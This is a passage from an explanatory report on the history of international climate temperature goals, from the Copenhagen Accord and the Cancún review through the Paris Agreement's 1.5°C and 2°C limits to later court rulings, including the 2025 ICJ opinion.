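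*China defends role at Copenhagen* (2009) reports that China's foreign ministry disputed this account, calling British criticism an attempt to shirk rich countries' obligations and sow discord among developing ones. Beijing Review (2010) wrote that Premier Wen Jiabao had met leaders of the small islands and "fully understood" their requests on temperature, but China could have sympathised with them and still opposed a 1.5°C limit during the drafting. According to Dawn, Ramesh blamed Denmark for the leaked draft and for what he called a failed "ambush" of the emerging economies.

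China probably pressed hardest against 1.5°C on the last night, but even without China, the limit would have had little chance of becoming the main goal. The EU and the other rich countries had come to Copenhagen supporting 2°C, and no large emitter had offered cuts consistent with anything lower. An analysis cited in Dialogue Earth's *Copenhagen discord* found that the pledges made by then would lead to 3.5°C of warming.

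### Why the COP only "took note"

Rasmussen presented the Accord to all the parties at about 3 a.m. on Saturday and gave them an hour to consider it. Tuvalu's delegate replied that others were offering his people money to "sell our future", and that "our future is not for sale". He was referring to the Accord's promises of $30 billion for 2010–2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020. Bolivia objected to having only an hour to decide on millions of lives and called for a limit of 1°C. Venezuela's delegate had banged her country's nameplate on the table for attention until her hand bled. Sudan's delegate compared the Accord to the Holocaust, and several states demanded that he withdraw the remark.

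The small islands disagreed about the document. The Maldives regretted that it set no 1.5°C limit but pleaded with other developing countries not to abandon it. Grenada, speaking for AOSIS, defended the process as legitimate because its own prime minister had taken part. Tuvalu had not been in the room where the text was drafted. Countries that had helped write it could see its mention of 1.5°C as a gain, but those that received it at three in the morning saw mainly the 2°C limit.

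Most countries wanted to adopt the Accord, and the American delegate put the number of opponents at "five or six". Britain proposed adopting it and recording who had objected, but Rasmussen ruled that the consensus requirement did not allow this. After hours of consultation, a vice-president of the conference, Philip Weech of the Bahamas, read out a one-line solution in which the COP "takes note" of the Accord. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its fifteenth session* (2010) confirms that there was no consensus to go further than this.

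Taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists. The Accord therefore bound nobody, and the convention's institutions had no mandate to carry it out. States that supported it could add their names to a list, and more than a hundred did. China had helped negotiate the Accord, but its delegate asked what it meant to associate with a text that a "very small group" had negotiated.

### Cancún and the review clause

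A year later, at COP16 in Cancún, Mexico, governments turned the main points of the Accord into a formal decision. They agreed to hold warming below 2°C, now measured from the pre-industrial level. They also recognized the need to consider strengthening the goal, including to 1.5°C, in a review based on the best available science. The review would start in 2013 and finish by 2015, and the COP was then to take "appropriate action".

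Bolivia objected again, this time alone. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that the pledges behind the decision would allow the world to warm by 4°C. The conference president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one country a veto. She noted Bolivia's objection and declared the decision adopted, and most delegates applauded.

Almost the same content passed a year later under the consensus rule that had stopped the Accord. The Mexican hosts had kept their consultations open and produced no secret text, so other critics had less to object to, and Bolivia's allies did not join its objection. Whether objections block a decision depends on how many states object, how the chair has treated them and probably which states they are. It's hard to imagine Espinosa overruling the United States or China as she overruled Bolivia.

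Both sides could accept the review clause because it let them adopt a limit without agreeing that the limit was safe. The large emitters had 2°C as the goal, and the review committed them only to a discussion. The islands could treat 2°C as provisional and sign without conceding that it met Article 2. The clause also gave them a date, a scientific procedure and an official mention of 1.5°C. The parties had agreed to consider strengthening the goal, but not weakening it.

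The islands hoped that new evidence would support their case. The IPCC's next assessment was due in time for the review, and successive assessments had tended to find more risk at lower temperatures. Benjamin and Thomas (2016), in *1.5 To Stay Alive*, attribute the later inclusion of 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement mainly to the expert discussions in this review.

While the choice of limit was left open, emissions continued. People emitted about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 to 2015, enough to warm the world by roughly 0.09°C. By the IPCC's later figures, this used up nearly a quarter of the carbon budget that remained in 2011 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The islands had little choice but to wait, because no large emitter was ready to cut emissions faster to meet a lower limit. But the delay gradually favoured the higher limit, because continued emissions made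 the lower one harder to meet.

### What the islands gained and what they didn't

AOSIS members have about 1 per cent of the world's people, but in 2009 they made up more than a fifth of the convention's 194 parties. Together with the least developed countries, they made up about two-fifths. Watts (2009) counted more than 100 nations that wanted 1.5°C by the end of the Copenhagen conference in *What Was Agreed At Copenhagen*. This was a majority, but Papua New Guinea's proposed voting rule would have required about 130 if every party had voted. The talks did not use votes, but the numbers made it difficult to dismiss 1.5°C as the wish of a few atolls, and any small group that claimed to speak for the world had to include some islands.

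The islands also had a strong moral position, because they had contributed least to the problem and could lose their countries to it. Before the Copenhagen conference, President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives drew worldwide attention to this by holding a cabinet meeting underwater. Other leaders could reject 1.5°C on paper, but it was much harder to tell Nasheed in person that saving his country would cost too much. This moral pressure worked best for leaders who were in the negotiating room, and the hosts decided whom to admit.

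Outside experts made up for some of the islands' lack of staff. The Potsdam scientists supplied the evidence that 2°C was too high, and lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development in London had advised the alliance since its early years. A delegation of a few people needs such help to follow dozens of parallel meetings and draft a clause that stays in the text. Bolon notes that many small states still struggle to pay for travel to the talks.

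With these strengths, the alliance got a number into the text, but it could not make anyone cut emissions. The table compares the alliance's September 2009 demands with what governments agreed.

| AOSIS demand | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Cancún decision, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming well below 1.5°C | Below 2°C; 1.5°C to be considered by 2015 | Below 2°C; review in 2013–2015 to consider 1.5°C |
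| Concentrations well below 350 ppm | No figure | No figure |
| Global emissions peak by 2015 | "As soon as possible" | As soon as possible |
| Global emissions cut by more than 85% by 2050 | No figure | No figure; parties to work on one |
| Rich countries cut emissions by more than 45% by 2020 | Each country sets its own target | Each country sets its own target |
| A mechanism for loss and damage, with insurance and compensation | Nothing | A work programme |

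The islands made the most progress on the demand that required the least of other states at the time. Compensation was the hardest to win because it would have turned a moral claim into a financial obligation. In 2015, governments gave loss and damage its own article in the Paris Agreement, but the accompanying decision ruled out using that article as a basis for liability or compensation, as the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* explains.

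## What did the 2013–2015 expert review conclude?

The Cancún decision required governments to review the 2°C goal by 2015. They had to judge whether it was adequate in light of Article 2, consider tightening it to 1.5°C, and assess whether the world was on course to meet it. At COP18 in 2012 they set up the Structured Expert Dialogue, a series of meetings at which delegates could question scientists in person before deciding.

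### How the dialogue worked

Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, and Zou Ji, a Chinese economist, co-facilitated the dialogue. Their final report, the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), covers four sessions held alongside the ordinary negotiations between June 2013 and February 2015. More than 70 experts took part, including 30 from the IPCC, which was then publishing its Fifth Assessment, and others from bodies such as the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the Pacific islands' regional environment programme. Delegates asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers, because several experts often replied to the same question.

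At the June 2014 session, according to UNFCCC's *Summary report on the third meeting of the structured expert dialogue* (2014), a delegate asked where adaptation ends and loss and damage begins. An IPCC expert replied that even a forced move counts as adaptation if the community can still pursue the development it wants, and that any risk remaining after strong efforts to adapt counts as loss and damage. Participants objected that small island states could hardly treat relocation as an option, since it would upend their people's livelihoods and culture. Delegates also asked how the IPCC could rate the present risk to unique ecosystems and communities as "moderate" when it was already high in many places. The experts answered that a single global rating hides regional differences.

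Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report did not need governments' approval. Fischlin and Zou wrote it with help from the convention's secretariat. The parties had asked for a factual account, and the two cautioned that what the experts had told delegates did not take precedence over the IPCC's findings. But they also condensed the discussions into ten messages and ended by advising how to restate the limit, the kind of advice the IPCC has always declined to give. This made their conclusions unusually clear, but governments that disliked the conclusions could point out that they had never approved them.

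### What a temperature limit leaves out

Fischlin and Zou's first message was that a temperature limit "serves its purpose well". Governments had agreed on one, and scientists could translate it into a budget for emissions. But the experts pointed to two harms that temperature tracks poorly. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic whatever the temperature, and how fast the sea rises depends on when people emit as well as how much, so earlier cuts keep the sea lower.

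The co-facilitators argued that adding limits on ocean acidity or sea level would only reinforce the case for urgent emissions cuts. But an acidity limit could also change which gases governments cut. Cutting methane slows warming but does almost nothing for ocean acidity, so a government relying on methane cuts would have to cut more carbon dioxide instead. Fischlin and Zou suggested that governments could allow for effects that a temperature limit misses by keeping warming below 2°C.

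Jason Lowe, of the UK's Hadley Centre for climate research, went further and suggested setting several temperature limits, each with its own probability, because the thresholds for large changes in the climate may interact. Governments would then have had to state what odds they accepted. His proposal is not among the review's ten messages.

Delegates also asked whether they could set interim temperature limits for each decade. IPCC experts advised against this because natural variation can make warming seem to pause for years, which could mislead governments into relaxing. They recommended basing any revision of the goal on emissions, which are well documented and translate clearly into long-term warming.

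### Acceptable to whom?

At the first session Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on impacts, split the question of what is dangerous into four parts: which impacts to avoid, in what sort of future world, with what probability and for whom. The parts depend on each other because a flood that a wealthy country with strong institutions can absorb may ruin a poorer one, so the same warming can be dangerous in one future and bearable in another. Like the IPCC in 2007, Field treated the answers as value judgements. A year later, when the world had warmed by about 0.85°C, he urged delegates to ask whether the harm already visible, such as shrinking glaciers and falling wheat and maize yields, had crossed the threshold in Article 2.

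Field proposed looking for the point at which local people's losses pass from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and Fischlin and Zou adopted the idea in their third message. They wanted regional and local judgements to complement the global ones. Petra Tschakert, an IPCC author, gave a reason for this, explaining that worldwide economic losses at 2°C look moderate partly because the poor "are too poor to come up in the statistics". A farming family that loses an income of a few hundred dollars a year may lose everything it has, but world output barely changes.

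Local judgments of what is safe are hard to combine into one global limit. The experts acknowledged that present warming can already be unsafe for a village that suffers severe damage, while the UN Environment Programme's representatives observed that societies are ready to tolerate some harm. The world would already have passed a limit based on the most exposed village, but a limit based on an average would not reflect that village's damage. Fischlin and Zou offered no rule for choosing between these approaches, which left the choice to the parties. Because the parties decide by consensus, people who find 2°C unacceptable cannot lower the limit unless the states that find it tolerable agree.

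The experts did not offer an economic basis for the limit either. Ottmar Edenhofer, the economist who co-chaired the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, told delegates that current knowledge was not enough to determine the best balance between cutting emissions, adapting and accepting the remaining damage. He was directly rejecting the use of an economically optimal level of warming to set the limit, at least with the models available then. The IPCC experts also said that cost would not determine whether to pursue 1.5°C.

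### From guardrail to defence line

Fischlin and Zou's best-known conclusion is that the idea of a guardrail "no longer works". They used the word to mean a limit that guarantees full protection as long as warming stays below it. People were already suffering significant harm at 0.85°C, so no higher limit could guarantee full protection.

The evidence from the expert dialogue contradicted the common view that 2°C is the border between safe and dangerous warming. At 2°C, the experts expected some species to be unable to migrate fast enough to stay in a suitable climate. They rated the risk to crops as high, though farmers could reduce it, and the risk of mass coral bleaching as very high. Few supporters of the 2°C guardrail had promised that warming below it would be safe. The German council, for example, had allowed for substantial climate damage within the range it considered tolerable.

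The experts also explained why 2°C was still worth defending. Without new policies, the world was heading for about 4°C. They saw no way for farmers to adapt enough at that level to reduce the very high risk to crops. A World Bank expert projected that water availability would fall by 20 per cent at 2°C and by 50 per cent at 4°C.

Fischlin and Zou therefore recommended treating 2°C as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and added that less warming would be better. The guardrail view implies that governments would have done enough if policies put the world on course for 1.9°C. If 2°C is a defence line, they would have avoided the worst outcome but would still have a reason to cut emissions further, since each additional tenth of a degree does harm.

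A duty to keep warming as low as possible has no clear end point, and neither did the wording that Austria proposed in 1991. How low is possible depends on how much governments will spend, so applying this duty means considering cost, which the experts had set aside. The 2°C limit remained useful because it gave people a definite point at which they could say that governments had failed.

### Half a unit of risk

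Delegates from countries that wanted a 1.5°C limit needed to know how much harm the lower limit would avoid. The IPCC could not tell them directly because researchers had published little on 1.5°C. For its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC had rated 102 key risks for the present, for 2030–2040, and for 2080–2100 at both 2°C and 4°C of warming.

Katharine Mach of the IPCC used the ratings for 2030–2040 as a rough substitute for ratings at 1.5°C, because the world would be roughly 1.5°C warmer by then under every emissions scenario. She defined one unit of risk as a step from one level to the next, for instance from very low to low. On average, the key risks were half a unit higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C, which is equivalent to half of the risks moving up one level and the others staying the same.

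Mach warned delegates that the IPCC had not designed its ratings for this comparison, and that the two periods are not strictly comparable. The mismatch could bias the result in either direction. By the 2030s the sea will not yet have risen as far as it would if warming stayed at 1.5°C for centuries, so using the 2030s as a substitute makes 1.5°C look safer than it is. But people in the 2080s may be richer and better protected than people today, which would make 2°C look less harmful.

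Another problem is that the average gives every step equal weight, so a move from very low to low risk in one place counts as much as a move from medium to medium-high in another. Nor can anybody convert half a unit into lives or money. The figure supports Field's reading that experts consistently rated 2°C as worse, but a government cannot use it to work out how much to pay for the difference.

The experts compared the two limits and concluded that at 1.5°C, most species could keep pace with the changing climate, up to half of the coral reefs might survive, and sea level rise might stay below one metre. But the 1.5°C limit would be harder to meet. Countries would need the same technologies as for 2°C but would have to build them faster and reduce energy demand sooner. Every available scenario also involved an overshoot, in which warming exceeds 1.5°C before people bring it back down by removing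 carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale.

Fischlin and Zou accepted that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust" but still advised governments, as a precaution, to push the defence line as low as possible. Nobody knew whether the risks between 1.5°C and 2°C rose gradually or jumped at some point, and some evidence from past climates suggested jumps. They reasoned that stopping at 1.5°C would mean spending more than necessary if the risks rose gradually, but allowing 2°C might cause damage that governments couldn't undo if the risks jumped.

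An opponent of the lower limit could reply that its costs were also uncertain. Edenhofer argued that cutting emissions carries risks, but not of severe, widespread and irreversible harm. His argument is convincing for wind farms or efficient buildings, but less so for growing crops on a vast scale, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which many of the scenarios relied on. The IPCC experts warned that this could threaten biodiversity and raise food prices.

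The review's finding on progress was much less open to dispute. Global emissions had grown faster between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the previous three decades, and states' Cancún pledges were more consistent with 3°C than with 2°C. To stay below 2°C, governments would need to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 3 per cent a year after 2030 if they acted early, or by about 6 per cent a year if they only kept their Cancún pledges until then.

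### What governments did with the findings

The convention's two standing committees, one for scientific advice and one for implementation, were supposed to use the report to prepare a decision for the Paris conference. When they met in Bonn in June 2015, Saudi Arabia and other states kept the report's conclusions out of the negotiating text for the new agreement. Saudi Arabia exports more oil than any other country, and a lower temperature limit means a smaller carbon budget. The consensus rule let the objectors block the conclusions by withholding their agreement, without showing that the experts were wrong.

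In December, COP21 adopted a separate decision on the review. According to the UNFCCC, the parties decided they should act "urgently and ambitiously" while recognizing "the technological, economic and institutional challenges". The second phrase closely matches Fischlin and Zou's sixth message, about how hard it would be to stay below 2°C.

The idea of a defence line had more influence on the Paris Agreement, which the same conference adopted. Fischlin and Zou had suggested a buffer zone that would keep warming "well below 2 °C", and the agreement uses the same words. The UNFCCC secretariat calls the review a contributing factor in the decision to strengthen the goal. The secretariat helped run the review and may overrate the review's effect, but Benjamin and Thomas reached a similar conclusion in their study of the islands' campaign. The shared wording is weaker evidence, since the small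 islands had been asking for "well below" 1.5°C since 2009. The review probably contributed by making their demand respectable, because after two years of public questioning no delegation could credibly argue that 2°C was safe.

### The second review

The parties had asked for a proposal on the next review's scope by 2018, but they did not agree on the scope until COP25 in Madrid in 2019. They narrowed it considerably, as the table shows.

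| | First review (2013–2015) | Second review (2020–2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the goal | Is it adequate, and should it be stricter? | What does it mean, and how can states reach it? |
| Question about progress | Is the world on course? | What is the combined effect of states' actions? |
| Could it lead to a new goal? | Yes | No |
| Expert dialogue | Four sessions, over 70 experts | Three meetings, over 100 experts |
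| Conclusion on 1.5°C | Weaker evidence, but governments should aim lower than 2°C | Not safe, but safer than 2°C |

The parties agreed in advance that the second review would not reinterpret or redefine the goal. This probably suited both the islands, which had won a mention of 1.5°C in a treaty and could lose it if others reopened the text, and the large emitters, which did not want to discuss an even lower limit.

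The second dialogue filled many of the gaps that the first had found. UNFCCC's *Structured expert dialogue on the second periodic review* (2022) reported considerably more evidence on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C. At 1.5°C, half as many people would face water stress as at 2°C, and farmers could avoid significant declines in crop yields. The experts now considered the Fifth Assessment's risk ratings, on which the first review had relied, rather conservative. In 2015 they had hoped that up to half of coral reefs might survive 1.5°C of warming, but by 2022 they expected 70 to 90 per cent of warm-water reefs to disappear. They still could not say whether risks would rise gradually or jump at tipping points.

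The co-facilitators concluded that even 1.5°C of warming was "not safe", though less dangerous than 2°C. A similar finding about 2°C had led Fischlin and Zou to recommend a lower limit in 2015, but in 2022 the mandate ruled out that step. A stricter limit would have had little practical meaning by then anyway, since the world had already warmed by 1.1°C and carbon dioxide emissions would have had to halve by 2030 even to meet the existing one. The parties closed the review at COP27 without changing the goal.

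### Whether to hold more reviews

Governments originally planned to repeat the review at least every seven years, which would make the next one due by 2029, but since 2024 they have been discussing whether to continue it at all. The main argument for stopping is that the review duplicates the global stocktake, in which states assess their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years, using much of the same science. The argument for continuing is that the stocktake does not assess whether the goal itself is adequate. The periodic review is the only regular procedure governments created for that purpose, although they left the question out of the second round.

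Governments have been slow to choose. At COP29, they noted in the UNFCCC decision *Periodic review of the long-term global goal under the Convention* that they had begun to consider the matter, and postponed it to COP30. It was on the agenda there too, according to the UNFCCC's conference record, and returned to formal negotiations a year later in Antalya, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

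## How did the Paris Agreement come to contain two numbers, and what do they require?

When COP21 opened in Paris on 30 November 2015, governments had not agreed on a temperature goal for the new treaty, and the expert review's conclusions were still missing from the negotiating text. The small islands needed allies with more economic weight.

### How 1.5°C got into the text

According to Komai's news report from the conference, *#COP21*, 106 of the convention's 195 parties backed a 1.5°C limit. That was only slightly more than the hundred or so that had wanted it at the end of the Copenhagen conference, but in Paris large economies began to join them. The Washington Post reported that France, Canada and the United States increasingly recognized the target during the talks. The Vatican endorsed it two days before the talks ended.

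Months before the Paris conference, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, quietly assembled about 15 countries that wanted a strong treaty. In the closing days the group, now known as the High Ambition Coalition, grew to more than 100 and included the EU, the United States and many African, Caribbean and Pacific states, according to the Wilson Center. The coalition gave the island states powerful partners, which they had lacked at Copenhagen, where the rich countries backed 2°C and China resisted anything stricter.

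New research also helped by suggesting that each degree of warming would eventually raise sea levels by about 2.3 metres, and that the Greenland ice sheet might become unstable at around 1.5°C or just above. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who advised a research group working with the islands, argued that if the world aimed for 1.5°C and some technologies failed, it might still stay below 2°C. A government could therefore accept 1.5°C as a safety margin without believing that the world would meet it.

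Burkett (2016) notes in *Reading Between the Red Lines* that the United States had resisted the demand earlier in the negotiations. By the last week its secretary of state, John Kerry, was talking about 1.5°C "or as low as we can go" beneath 2°C, according to The Nation's *In the Final Hours of the Climate Talks*.

Komai, relying on campaigners who were following the talks, reported that the main opponents of the lower limit were Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. All three depended on selling oil and gas. Saudi Arabia replied that it too suffered from floods, heatwaves and drought, though this is a better reason to support a lower limit than to oppose one. Venezuela, which had protested against the Copenhagen Accord, now opposed the limit that many of the poorest countries wanted.

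Any of the three could have tried to block the treaty, since the conference worked by consensus, but the wording probably made it easier for them not to. Article 2.1(a) of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets the aim of "holding" warming to "well below 2 °C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. States can miss 1.5°C and still say they pursued efforts towards it. The opponents had already accepted 2°C at Cancún, and the treaty added the stricter limit only as an aspiration.

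The parties never said how far below 2°C counts as "well below". If "well below" means an even chance of staying under 1.7°C, the remaining carbon budget is almost four times as large as the one for an even chance of staying under 1.5°C. Two governments can therefore both claim to follow Article 2 while planning for very different emissions.

### Did the islands give up compensation for the number?

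One reading of the Paris negotiations is that the islands won 1.5°C by dropping their claim to compensation for loss and damage, the harm that people cannot prevent or adapt to. Documents obtained by the Indian journalist Nitin Sethi showed the United States pressing vulnerable countries to give up such rights, according to Democracy Now!'s *Loss and Damage* (2015). Calliari, in *Loss and Damage from Climate Change*, recounts that American and island negotiators held talks at the start of the second week, which Kerry called a "meeting of the minds". News that 1.5°C might enter the treaty emerged at about the same time, which fits this reading.

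Burkett, a law professor at the University of Hawaii, describes a different exchange. The islands and the least developed countries refused a treaty without a separate article on loss and damage. Rich countries, above all the United States, refused any wording that could lead to liability. Kerry said Congress would "never buy into" an agreement that created a legal remedy, and that including one would kill the deal, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *Not Fully Lost and Damaged*. The islands got Article 8. In return, the decision adopting the treaty states that Article 8 does not "provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

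This is the better-supported account. A bargain with the United States could not have secured 1.5°C by itself, because the strongest objections came from oil exporters who were not part of it. But the two issues were linked. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who presided over the conference, reminded delegates that nothing was agreed until everything was. By giving way on liability, the islands helped keep the United States in a treaty that included the 1.5°C figure they wanted.

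They gave up less than it might seem. The exclusion is in the accompanying decision, which is not legally binding, and not in the treaty, as Climate Home News' *Did the Paris deal rule out climate compensation?* points out. It covers only claims based on Article 8. States can still invoke older rules, such as the duty not to cause serious harm to other countries. A draft from 10 December said expressly that the exclusion did not affect existing rights, but the final version omits this. Burkett thought moving the exclusion out of the treaty was on balance a win for the islands, though she warned that pursuing claims elsewhere could damage the trust the compromise had built.

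The article also provides no money, and the treaty's finance provisions cover cutting emissions and adapting to climate change but not loss and damage. Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund only in 2022, and they again avoided any link to liability.

### From a global goal to national plans

Article 4 begins with two collective aims. Global emissions should peak as soon as possible, and in the second half of the century people should remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. This balance is the right target physically, because warming from carbon dioxide stops when net emissions reach zero. Burkett, writing for the Wilson Center, complained that it fell short of ending the use of fossil fuels and made the 1.5°C goal "almost entirely illusory", but the larger weakness is the date, the second half of the century.

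If carbon dioxide emissions fall in a straight line from today's 42 billion tonnes a year to zero in 2050, the world will emit about 500 billion tonnes more, which gives an even chance of staying below 1.7°C. If they fall in a straight line to zero in 2100, the world will emit about 1,550 billion tonnes more, and warming will more likely than not exceed 2°C, with a middle estimate of about 2.2°C. Both paths satisfy the timetable in Article 4, but the second misses the temperature goal in Article 2.

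To pursue these aims, states follow a repeating five-year cycle:

1. Each state writes its own climate plan, its nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits it nine to twelve months before the relevant COP.
2. It takes domestic measures aimed at fulfilling the plan, and every two years it reports its emissions and progress.
3. Outside experts check that the reports are clear and consistent.
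4. Every five years, beginning in 2023, the parties hold the global stocktake of their collective progress.
5. Each state then writes its next plan, taking the stocktake into account. The new plan "will represent a progression" beyond the old one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition".

The design rests on the hope that repeated rounds of voluntary plans will together be enough to meet the limits, and it relies almost entirely on peer pressure. The experts in step 3 may not review whether a plan is adequate, and the stocktake may not single out any state. Each state also explains why its own plan is fair, and states tend to choose the measure of fairness that favors them.

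Article 15 sets up a compliance committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a state fails to submit a plan, but it cannot examine the plan's contents, which each state writes for itself. By April 2025 it had opened cases against 171 parties, nearly nine in ten, for missing a deadline, according to Rajamani's *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*. The committee could do little more than ask these states about their plans and offer help.

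### The gap in 2015

Governments knew when they adopted the treaty that their first plans would not meet its goal. They wrote the figures into the decision adopting it, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016). The plans would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, counting all greenhouse gases, while keeping warming below 2°C would require cutting them to 40 billion, or 27 per cent less.

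Even this understated the problem, because the 40 billion tonnes was the level for "below 2°C", the Cancún goal, and not for the stricter "well below 2°C" that governments were adopting in the same document. They gave no figure for 1.5°C and invited the IPCC to supply one in a report due in 2018, so they adopted that limit before they knew what it would require of them by 2030.

Governments also did not decide who should close the gap. If they had divided the 40 billion tonnes equally among the 8.5 billion or so people expected in 2030, each person would have received 4.7 tonnes. The United States would have received about 1.6 billion tonnes, roughly a quarter of its 2015 emissions, and India about 7 billion, more than twice its 2015 emissions. If every state had instead cut its planned emissions by the same 27 per cent, countries with high emissions per person would have kept most of their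 advantage. The choice of formula would have shifted billions of tonnes of allowed emissions between countries, and no formula had any prospect of consensus.

In Article 2.2, the parties committed to carrying out the agreement in a way that reflects equity and "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all states must act but richer ones and larger past emitters should do more. These principles do not rule out any particular division of the effort. The Kyoto Protocol had fixed national emissions budgets, but only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. In Paris, governments gave up fixed national shares in return for almost every state taking part.

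### Which parts are binding?

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but not all of its provisions create legal obligations, as *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) explains. Lawyers distinguish a duty of result, which a state breaches if it does not produce the required outcome, from a duty of conduct, which requires it to make a proper effort. The main provisions on emissions divide as follows.

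| Provision | What states undertake | Legal character |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2.1(a) | Hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts towards 1.5°C | Collective aim, with no national shares |
| Article 4.1 | Peak emissions, then balance them with removals | Collective aim |
| Article 4.2, first sentence | Prepare, submit and maintain an NDC | Duty of result |
| Article 4.2, second sentence | Take domestic measures with the aim of fulfilling the NDC | Duty of conduct |
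| Article 4.3 | Make each NDC go beyond the last and reflect the highest possible ambition | Disputed |
| Article 4.4 | Rich states lead with targets covering their whole economies | Recommendation |
| Article 4.9 | Submit a new NDC every five years | Duty of result |

A state therefore breaches the treaty if it submits no plan, but not if it submits one, makes a serious effort and misses its target.

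The United States insisted on this structure. On the last day, its lawyers found that the final draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, instead of the "should" they had expected. A binding duty might have needed approval from the Senate, which would have refused it. The Wilson Center quotes Kerry's warning, "We cannot do this", although it describes the disputed clause as being about finance. The French hosts treated the word as a drafting error and changed it to "should".

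### How 1.5°C became the main number

Later conferences put more emphasis on 1.5°C. At Glasgow in 2021 the parties resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to that level, and at Dubai in 2023 they encouraged one another to submit plans aligned with it. Rajamani, a professor of international law at Oxford, counted four mentions of 1.5°C in the main Glasgow decision and twelve in the one from Dubai.

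Courts were meanwhile applying the global limits to individual governments. In June 2015, before the Paris conference, a court in The Hague ruled for the environmental group Urgenda and ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020. The judges relied on the IPCC's 2007 finding that industrial countries as a group would need cuts of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 for a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C, and they treated the bottom of that range as the minimum for the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 on human rights grounds. The country narrowly met the target, helped by the fall in energy use during the pandemic.

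The European Court of Human Rights took up the question in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case that an association of older Swiss women brought because heatwaves endangered their health. In April 2024 it ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. The Swiss authorities had missed their own 2020 emissions target and had never calculated a carbon budget or any comparable limit. The judges cited the 1.5°C limit but left Switzerland to work out its own share. Two months later both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough.

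In January 2026 the Hague District Court found the Dutch state's climate policy unlawful because it was not an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands, had sued the state. In the decade since the first *Urgenda* ruling, the standard in Dutch courts had moved from 2°C to 1.5°C.

These judges are deriving individual countries' obligations from the global goal case by case, which the parties would not do in Paris. They can do this only where courts are independent and governments usually obey them, so the method puts most pressure on states that already have relatively strict climate policies. Higher courts can also overturn these rulings, as happened in Brazil after a federal court in Porto Alegre required the authorities to take 1.5°C into account when licensing coal plants.

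### The world court's opinion

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave its opinion on what international law obliges states to do about climate change. The case began with a campaign by 27 students in Fiji, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, and the UN General Assembly later requested the opinion. It is not binding on governments, but other courts treat such opinions as authoritative.

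The judges held that the temperature goal in Article 2 is a "specification and quantification" of the 1992 promise to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, as quoted on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. This gave legal backing to the political link governments had made between the convention and the numbers. The judges also declared 1.5°C the "primary temperature goal" under the agreement.

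The International Court of Justice based this reading on the Glasgow and Dubai decisions. Under the law of treaties, the meaning of a text can depend on what the parties later agree it means. The Court held that COP decisions count as such an agreement only if they "express agreement in substance" on how to interpret the treaty. Rajamani objects that the judges never tested the two decisions against that standard. Both decisions reaffirm the whole of the Paris wording, including "well below 2°C", so parties may have agreed to take 1.5°C more seriously without agreeing to drop 2°C.

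Her criticism carries extra weight because she was counsel for Vanuatu, one of the states that wanted a strong opinion. Governments' conduct at COP30 in Belém, four months after the opinion, also supports it, since they again reaffirmed the full wording and did not mention the court. Judge Dire Tladi made a better argument in a separate declaration. He argued that treating 2°C as the main target would defeat the treaty's purpose, because the treaty commits states to act on the best available science, which now shows much more harm at 2°C. That is a sound reason for states to aim at 1.5°C, but it does not show that they had already agreed to.

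The judges also limited states' freedom to decide what their plans contain. Each NDC must be more demanding than the last, reflect the state's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an "adequate contribution" to the goal. States must prepare them with "stringent" care, and the standard varies with their past emissions and level of development. The judges reached this result by reading "will" in Article 4.3 as a command. Rajamani finds this unconvincing, since the drafters wrote "shall" in eleven of the article's nineteen paragraphs and could have written it here. She reads "will" as a strong expectation. She is more persuaded by the requirements on content, which she thinks follow from the treaty's purpose and from states' wider duty to prevent harm.

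Together, the plans must be capable of achieving the goal, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). But the judges gave no formula for dividing the effort, so no one can tell from the opinion alone whether a particular plan is adequate. If the plans fall short, each government can argue that others are responsible. The treaty's bodies cannot settle the argument, because their rules bar them from judging what a plan contains. For more than a decade, governments have been discussing what features NDCs should have. They failed again to agree at COP31 in November 2026 and postponed the question to the next session, as Chatterjee and Kung report.

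### The United States outside the agreement

The United States is no longer a party to the Paris Agreement. President Trump announced the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The country is due to leave the Framework Convention itself in 2027. It sent no delegation to COP31, the second year in a row it stayed away (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). It has also abandoned President Biden's 2024 emissions pledge, and this has raised the UN's estimate of future warming (Harlan, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, 2026).

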